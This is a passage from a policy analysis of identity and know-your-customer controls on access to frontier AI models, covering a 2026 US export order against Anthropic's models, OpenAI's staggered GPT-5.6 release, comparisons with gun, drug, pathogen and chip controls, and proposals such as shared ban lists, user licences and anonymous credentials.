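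Whether this covers an AI model depends on what the company releases. The model's weights, or parameters, are the clearest case. Some of Anthropic's employees handle the weights, so a control on them could bar foreign researchers from their own work. Ordinary users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than singling out dangerous answers.

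Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a model a prompt and reading the reply is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

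The government's best reply is that distillation can leak a model's capabilities in practice, not just in theory. But distillation copies only some of a model's behaviour and doesn't reveal its weights, and the comparison with object code suggests that the law allows this kind of leak. BIS's advice on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also supports the critics' case, as does the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not yet become law and that critics of the November chip rule also cite.

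Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review describes it as novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Its case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had also asked Lutnick for his evidence and his conditions for restoring access.

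### Sorting users by nationality

A ban on all foreign persons, like the parent-company test for renters of AI chips, has better coverage than a list of names but many more false exclusions. It shuts out most of the world's population, nearly all of them harmless. It doesn't cover American criminals, and an intelligence service can get around it by recruiting an American as a proxy buyer.

To apply the ban selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's legal status, not just their citizenship, because export law does not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A German engineer with a green card could use Fable, but a German colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Online companies don't usually hold records that distinguish between them.

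| Evidence | What it shows | Does it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection seems to come from | No. Foreigners live in the United States and Americans travel |
| Payment card and billing address | Where the customer banks or receives bills | No. American banks serve foreign residents |
| American driving licence | Name, age and address | No. States also license foreign drivers |
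| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | No. The holder may also be an American citizen or a permanent resident |
| US passport | American citizenship, with rare exceptions | Yes, but many citizens don't have one |
| Permanent resident card | Permission to live in the country permanently | Yes, if it is genuine and still valid |

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users in the United States, 60,000 of them foreign persons, and another 20,000 American users abroad (all invented figures). Blocking every connection from abroad would wrongly exclude the 20,000 Americans and still admit the 60,000 foreign persons, who would make up 6 per cent of the remaining users. Any one of those foreign persons could put the company in breach of the order.

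Documents would be more accurate but much slower to check. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID in April, but a driving licence would satisfy that check without showing whether the holder was a foreign national. Anthropic says Fable is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them had to match a live face to a document, NIST's limit of one false rejection in 100 would still allow a million honest people to be rejected. No company could handle those cases in 90 minutes, or probably even in 18 days.

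Business customers make screening harder still, because one account may serve thousands of employees, and a company that builds a product on the model may have users whom Anthropic never deals with directly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Employers already have some of this information, because a federal hiring form records whether each worker is a citizen, a permanent resident or another kind of non-citizen. Anthropic could therefore have sorted its own staff in the United States far more easily than its customers.

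A company that can't tell permitted users from forbidden ones must either refuse everybody or admit only those whose status it already knows. Anthropic refused everybody on 12 June, and two weeks later the government switched to admitting known users. Its letter of 26 June attached a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Their nationality no longer mattered because the government now relied on employers to know their staff. This arrangement was much easier to run, but Lutnick could change the list at any time, and everyone outside it, American or foreign, still had no access to Mythos.

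### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On the same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it opened them only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved customers case by case, on criteria that remained unclear, according to a report by The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

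| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request to the company |
| Formal test for access | Nationality | Nationality, then a list of organisations | Approval as a trusted partner |
| Customers during the restriction | None | None at first, then listed organisations | A small group of partners |
| End of the restriction | 30 June | 30 June, though Anthropic still limited access | Government cleared a broad launch by 8 July |

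The preview did less damage because it began as an allow list, so nobody lost a tool they already relied on and OpenAI didn't have to determine anyone's nationality. Foreign customers outside the group still had to wait, as did nearly all American customers. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners who needed them.

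Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A 2 June executive order had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models, and had said that it did not create mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order to Anthropic made such requests voluntary in name only. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but Kessler's testimony supports the think tank's interpretation, because he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

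The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but it worries that secret criteria would let an administration favour its friends, for example by treating one political party as a trusted partner and not the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

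### Allies without access

The order showed governments and companies outside the United States how quickly they could lose access to an American model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that it strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. The European Commission had just announced a package of sovereignty measures, and a group of British firms planned a national model. RUSI also expects more countries to build on open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. These projects have several causes, and most would probably have gone ahead without the order.

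The order immediately hurt people who protect computer systems. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, also concluded that the order had hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while denying Britain the best American models.

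RUSI's main complaint is about accountability. It asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal, though it doesn't object to tiers as such. It contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators a published legal basis for demanding access to a model to evaluate it. Under the American order, only Anthropic could apply for a licence. A foreign company that lost access to Fable on 12 June could not apply itself, and there was no American office to which it could prove that it was harmless.

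## When identity controls stop determined actors, and what that means for AI

The eight cases control very different things, but the same questions apply to each of them.

| Case | What the check identifies | Type of list | Substitutes | Watched after approval? | Best evidence of effect | Main failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun checks and permits | Buyer | Exclusion list, plus an allow list in some states | Private sales, street guns, theft | Rarely | Firearm deaths fell after Connecticut adopted permits and rose after Missouri repealed them | Missing records, sales outside shops | Delay, loss of privacy |
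| Cold medicine logs | Buyer and quantity | Neither (a registry with a limit per buyer) | Imported methamphetamine | Purchases only | 36% fewer laboratories found, no detectable fall in drug use | Pooled purchases, imports | Burden on patients |
| Terrorist watchlist and port card | Traveller or worker | Exclusion list for flights, allow list for ports | Other targets and routes | Partly | No measured effect on attacks | Attackers whom nobody has listed | Secret errors |
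| Pathogen laboratories | Scientist and laboratory | Allow list | Natural sources of most organisms | Yes, for the most dangerous organisms | No reported thefts in 2024, which is weak evidence | Approved insiders | Delay, dearer research |
| DNA orders | Customer and sequence | Allow list for risky orders | Companies that don't screen | Rarely | No measured effect on misuse | Unscreened suppliers | Expert reviews |
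| AI chips | Company and its owners | Exclusion list, with some features of an allow list | Smuggled or Chinese chips | Rarely for chips sold, more easily for chips rented | Forbidden buyers resort to smuggling, on an uncertain scale | Shell companies | Delay for honest firms |
| AI company accounts | Account, sometimes a person or employer | Allow list for special models, bans for the rest | Other providers, open-weight models | Yes | Copying fell by 90–99% after bans and model changes, by the company's own measure | Replacement accounts | Wrongful bans, stored ID data |
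| June 2026 order | Nationality | Exclusion by legal status | Other models | Not relevant, since access stopped | None | Anthropic couldn't sort its users in time | All customers lost access |

Only the studies of guns and cold medicine support causal claims about harm, because states changed those laws at different times and shootings and drug laboratories are common enough to count. The chip case includes a randomised experiment, but it measured whether firms that set up companies ask for identification, not how many chips reach forbidden buyers. The evidence for the other cases consists of audits, prosecutions, complaints and companies' own figures. The evidence is therefore weakest for rare catastrophes, which are the main reason to restrict pathogens and powerful AI models.

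### Why the controls fail

An identity control can fail because it covers too few people, as happened when Abdulmutallab boarded his flight, but covering nearly everyone isn't enough to make it work. The pharmacy logs covered nearly every legal purchase, and the number of laboratories still rose again. The June order applied to every foreign national but to no American criminal. The large estimates for gun permits are what we would expect if coverage mattered most, since permits vet every buyer instead of looking for a few listed people. However, RAND has more confidence in the evidence for dealers' background checks, and permits also bring waiting and training.

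Proxy buyers explain more of the pattern, since they undermined the limits on cold medicine, the export rules for chips and the bans on AI accounts. The randomised experiment with company-formation firms provides the best evidence of how easily a buyer can hide. Pathogen laboratories may be an exception, because a scientist who handed anthrax to an outsider would risk prison and investigators would have only about 9,000 approved people to consider. An AI model's answer is easier to pass on than any of these goods, since copying it costs nothing and leaves no gap in an inventory.

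The causal evidence is strongest on displacement, but the results differ between cases. The limits on cold medicine reduced the number of laboratories without detectably reducing drug use, probably because importers replaced the lost supply. Firearm suicides, by contrast, fell by an estimated 15 to 33 per cent under Connecticut's permit law, although people there could still get guns in other ways. The most likely reason for the difference is motive. An importer has customers waiting and will look for another source, while someone in a suicidal crisis may not. If AI users behave similarly, identity checks will be more effective against impulsive misuse than against planned attacks.

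There are too few known cases of attacks by approved insiders to estimate their effect statistically. Sajid Akram held a valid licence for the guns used at Bondi Beach, and Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, had official access to the spores. As vetting improves, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining danger, because a strict allow list blocks easier ways to get access but doesn't stop attackers who already have permission.

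Monitoring after approval can catch both insiders and proxies because it is based on what people do. Connecticut's law on removing guns from people who show signs of danger had a larger estimated effect once police used it more often. Production recovered despite years of pharmacy logs, but those logs recorded only purchases, whereas an AI company can see the work its users do. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media posts against American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI banned them all. An identity check might have exposed the users' nationality but not the campaign.

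Monitoring works best on patterns that build up over time. It may come too late for a user who needs a single dangerous answer.

### Where to check an AI user

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models while people use them. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. Ansari considered none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

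The best way to find a determined developer is through their use of computing power, because training a powerful model takes hundreds or thousands of chips for months. Ansari points out that customer checks on training usually involve large, identifiable customers with long jobs, while checks on everyday use must handle a large number of small requests, many of them sent by software. The main weaknesses are that developers can hide behind shell companies and, in time, switch to Chinese chips.

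Some campaigners want to build much more on this control point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chips, with KYC checks on buyers and checks on where the chips are after sale. Governments could use the registry, together with limits built into the chips, to halt training above a set amount of computing power. One author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology may not exist yet. Even a perfect registry would not stop someone who wants an AI model's help with one attack, because that person needs an account, not a data centre.

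Identity controls are hardest to apply to general AI accounts. No list of future attackers exists, a clean account is easy to get, and a refused user can try another provider the same day. But the company can watch for misuse, so ID checks help most when they make it harder for banned users to return.

Identity checks are much better suited to special capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. There are few applicants, they have a reason to explain themselves, and the company can keep monitoring them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes this kind of control for all the most capable systems, with proof of identity, logs and the power to revoke access, so that the developer can trace each use to an accountable party. In *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties but considers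 such checks sensible when a developer gives a few partners early access to its best systems.

The remaining danger comes from approved users and anyone who takes over their accounts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this problem among the outside specialists whom developers allow to test their models. Their seven categories of risk include stolen credentials and "access persistence", in which someone keeps access that should have ended. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access a task requires, for a limited time. Their list of risks is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

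These precautions probably protect cybersecurity programmes better than biology ones. A security tester uses the model day after day, which gives the company time to notice a change. A biologist with bad intentions might need only a few answers, so more depends on vetting them beforehand.

### Errors among a billion users

OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a company of that size screened each user once and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent, that would be 1.2 million innocent people. At the same error rate, screening 100,000 applicants to a special tier would wrongly flag 100.

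A flag would also mean something different for an ordinary user than for a special-tier applicant. As an invented example, suppose that one in a million ordinary users is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 special-tier applicants (because attackers have a reason to apply), and that screening catches 90 per cent of the dangerous people in both groups.

| | Ordinary accounts | Special tier |
|---|---|---|
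| People screened | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Dangerous people | 1,200 | 10 |
| Dangerous people flagged | 1,080 | 9 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 1.2 million | about 100 |
| Correct flags | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 12 |
| Work, at ten minutes a review | about 200,000 hours | about 18 hours |

Reviewing the ordinary accounts would take about 110 people a full year, and nearly every case they opened would be a false alarm. In the special tier, reviewers would have time to spend a full day on each flag and call the applicant's employer.

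Repeated screening makes the problem worse. If the company screened everyone monthly and each month's errors were independent, about 14 million harmless users would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice the total would be lower because the same unusual users would be flagged repeatedly, and those users would be worse off than if the errors were independent.

Companies publish little about wrongful bans, but Anthropic releases some figures. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals for January to June 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the following six months. Bans more than doubled while appeals rose by about half, and the company reversed roughly 3 per cent of appealed bans in both periods. By comparison, the US government removed or downgraded 36 per cent of the listed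 people in GAO's study of watchlist complaints.

A low reversal rate could mean either that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers were hard to persuade. It also doesn't measure how accurate the bans were for the roughly 96 per cent of banned accounts whose owners didn't appeal. Many of those owners presumably ran spam or copying operations and had no case. If their bans were wrong as often as Anthropic found the appealed ones to be, about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably lower because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the 1,700 reversals include only the mistakes that users challenged and Anthropic accepted.

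### How long a refusal matters

No account check applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. A company that hosts such a model can check its customers, and Ansari notes that controls outside the model can remain in place after someone retrains it to remove its built-in safeguards. A determined actor can avoid those controls by running the model themselves.

The value of refusing someone a closed model therefore depends on how soon an open one can do the same work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, a user whom its developer refuses may find that skill in an open model in May. As a rough upper limit,

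time gained by refusing access = the shorter of the restriction and the open-weight lag

With a lag of 120 days, the 18 days of controls on Fable could gain at most 15 per cent of the available time. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, or 10 per cent. Restrictions this short might give developers time to fix a particular safeguard, but they do little to keep a capability out of circulation. A special tier that lasts for the life of a model can use the full 120 days if ordinary accounts can't get the same help.

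How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. RUSI calls the evidence for a lag of some months widely cited but contested. It reports that some open models were closing in on the leading systems in cybersecurity tests, while closed models kept an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. The user's own skill and the software around the model also matter, according to RUSI. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own custom software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A group like that may not need to wait for open models to catch up.

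Access controls can provide a short delay with each new closed model. Cybersecurity defenders can use these delays to repair vulnerabilities, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in four months, so a delay is worth less in biology unless someone uses it to prepare a vaccine or improve DNA screening.

### A shared exclusion list

AI companies already share technical signs of campaigns to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum. Hindustan Times notes that cybersecurity firms regularly share data on attacks in much the same way. A shared exclusion list would be a larger step, because a person banned by one company for serious misuse would lose access to every member's models.

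Supporters of closer cooperation have mostly asked for something milder. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends an information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Government agencies would send developers profiles of hostile groups, and developers would report incidents and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The US government's AI Action Plan had already proposed a similar centre, but for critical infrastructure operators that use AI rather than the companies that build it. The specialists in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), who work against online abuse such as scams and terrorist content, also want platforms to share warning signs in real time. One found it "very concerning" that companies were not working on the problem together.

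A list of banned users would stop some who move from one AI company to another. But a banned user could evade a list of email addresses by getting a new one, and a list based on passports would require every user to show one. People on the list could also still use open-weight models and services from developers outside the scheme. The list would burden general accounts most, even though that is where it is least likely to stop a determined actor.

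The people most likely to be banned by mistake include security researchers, novelists who ask about crimes, and anyone whose account has been hijacked. Under the present system, they can switch to a competitor. If every company had automatically copied Anthropic's bans in late 2025, the owners of the 1,700 restored accounts might have lost access to all the main AI services until they won their appeals. A shared list would also attract thieves and investigators. The Cato Institute raises the same objection to the records that KYC requirements would create, which could reveal what security firms are working on and where their clients are vulnerable.

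An appeal would have to begin with the company that issued the ban, because only that company has the evidence. The company should state the reason for the ban and when the entry expires, and an independent reviewer should be able to overrule it. Any correction must then reach every member automatically, so that the user doesn't have to repeat the appeal with each one. European users may have some legal help, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints about suspended accounts. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies only to services within the law's scope, so some banned users may not benefit.

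Sharing descriptions of harmful material avoids much of this trouble. Companies and hotlines that fight child abuse exchange hashes, short codes that let software recognise a known image without a copy of it. Anthropic uses such matching and reported 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearing house for these cases in the second half of 2025. A hash identifies a file, so it can't confuse two people with the same name. Hashes are less useful against cyberattacks or weapons research, where each request may be worded differently. A shared list of serious offenders could still be worthwhile if a match led only to further review, as with refused DNA customers.

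### A government licence for users

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require people to qualify before using AI, as they do before driving. It argues that existing rules cover developers and the businesses that offer AI products but largely leave out users. A public authority could also hear appeals and apply one standard across companies. A lighter version would be a registry of people who use dangerous capabilities, which would mainly help investigators after an attack.

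The United States has come closest to licensing users with the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, when the government approved OpenAI's customers case by case. The restrictions ended after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because the tests measured what the model could do, they could not show whether the government had chosen the right customers.

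Most of the criticism concerns arbitrary power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A statute could fix much of this, so the criticism applies more to licensing by private letter and telephone than to licensing itself.

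Other objections would apply even to a well-written law. The Cato Institute compares KYC for AI with the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes American banks report cash transactions above $10,000. According to Cato, the system cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports on customers but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, about one for every 100,000 reports. That ratio somewhat understates the system's value, because other agencies also use the reports and some criminals presumably avoid banks because of them. But it shows how easily a reporting duty can produce more information than anyone can use. An AI company will report every doubtful case if it faces fines for missing a dangerous customer but none for reporting a harmless one.

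The think tank also argues that such checks favour people who explain themselves fully. Suppose a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang make the same request to map a network. The tester explains the job fully, and the criminal gives the same explanation. This is the problem OpenAI faces with Daybreak, and a government licence wouldn't solve it, because officials would know even less than the company about what each user does afterwards.

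Licensing all users would also push some people to sources outside the licensing system. *The AI Driver's Licence* concedes that licensing has sometimes driven large parts of an industry to the black market. Someone refused an AI licence wouldn't need a black market, because downloading an open-weight model is usually legal.

Officials would probably wrongly exclude migrants without the right papers, people with old and irrelevant convictions, researchers without an employer, and perhaps critics of the government. Foreign users would have no vote and possibly no standing in court. Each refused applicant would need a written reason, a deadline for the decision, and a hearing before someone outside the licensing office. Temporary access to an ordinary model during the appeal would limit the harm. Such a system is feasible for thousands of specialists or the largest buyers of computing power,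 but for a billion ordinary users it would create an enormous bureaucracy to find a few people who could easily go elsewhere.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

A credential can prove that its holder is over 18, or is an accredited security tester, without revealing who the holder is. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. The issuer must first establish the fact, usually by looking at documents, but the AI company doesn't need to see them.

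*Personhood credentials* (2024) applies this idea to proving that a user is a real person. During enrolment, an issuer such as a government office checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from that issuer. During usage, an online service asks the user for proof of a valid credential and may then allow them a limited number of accounts. The service sees a code instead of the user's name. The code stays the same on each visit but differs from the code any other service sees, so two services can't combine their records to follow the same person.

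The number of people needed to open a given number of accounts is then

people needed = accounts ÷ (issuers × accounts allowed per credential)

if everyone obtains a credential from every issuer. With one issuer and one account per credential, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have required 24,000 people. With five issuers, 4,800 would have been enough. Having several issuers prevents any one of them from controlling access to the internet, but it also weakens the limit. And the limit does nothing about volume, since Alibaba's far larger campaign used only about 3,500 accounts. The company would still have to watch how much each account took.

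Later work has focused on making such systems acceptable to the people who must use them. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) makes design recommendations about security, usability and trust. The paper traces the idea to "proof of personhood" on blockchains (shared digital ledgers), where one person may pose as many to gain influence. One such network, Idena, gives its members a test that humans should pass and machines should fail, which becomes less reliable as AI improves. Another approach uses iris scans to check that each person enrols only once.

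Iris scanning has attracted the most opposition. Kenya suspended the best-known project, Worldcoin (now World), in 2023, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data. Sam Altman, who co-founded World, also runs OpenAI, whose products make it harder to tell people from machines, so he has an interest in selling the remedy to a problem his own company contributes to. This is a good reason to want more than one issuer, though it isn't evidence that the technology fails.

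Proof of personhood does very little to stop a determined attacker, because the attacker is a person. A credential for a narrower attribute would be more useful. Bodies that accredit penetration testers could issue one, and universities could do the same for members of registered laboratories. AI companies would see only the certificate. The June order would have been less disruptive if Americans and permanent residents had already held a credential that proved their status without revealing their names. Anthropic could then have kept serving them while excluding everyone else, although the rule would have been no fairer to the harmless people it excluded.

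Anonymity also makes it harder to share an exclusion list, because a company can't warn others about a person it has banned if they can't link that person's codes. Within a single company, though, these credentials make bans much stronger, because a banned person can't simply open another account. That helps against a copying operation, but it is harsh on an innocent user, who loses the usual way around a mistaken ban.

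Some people would be unable to get a credential because they lack documents or a suitable phone, or have an eye condition that defeats the scanner. Others would learn at enrolment that they already had one, because the system had confused them with someone else or a thief had enrolled in their name. NIST's limit of one wrong identification in 1,000 searches would allow 1.2 million wrong matches among 1.2 billion applicants. People who can't get a credential would have to appeal to the issuer, in person and with other evidence, because the AI company doesn't know who they are. Someone the company has banned for misuse needs to be able to appeal to the company instead, under the same anonymous code, so that an honest user can get the account back without giving their name.
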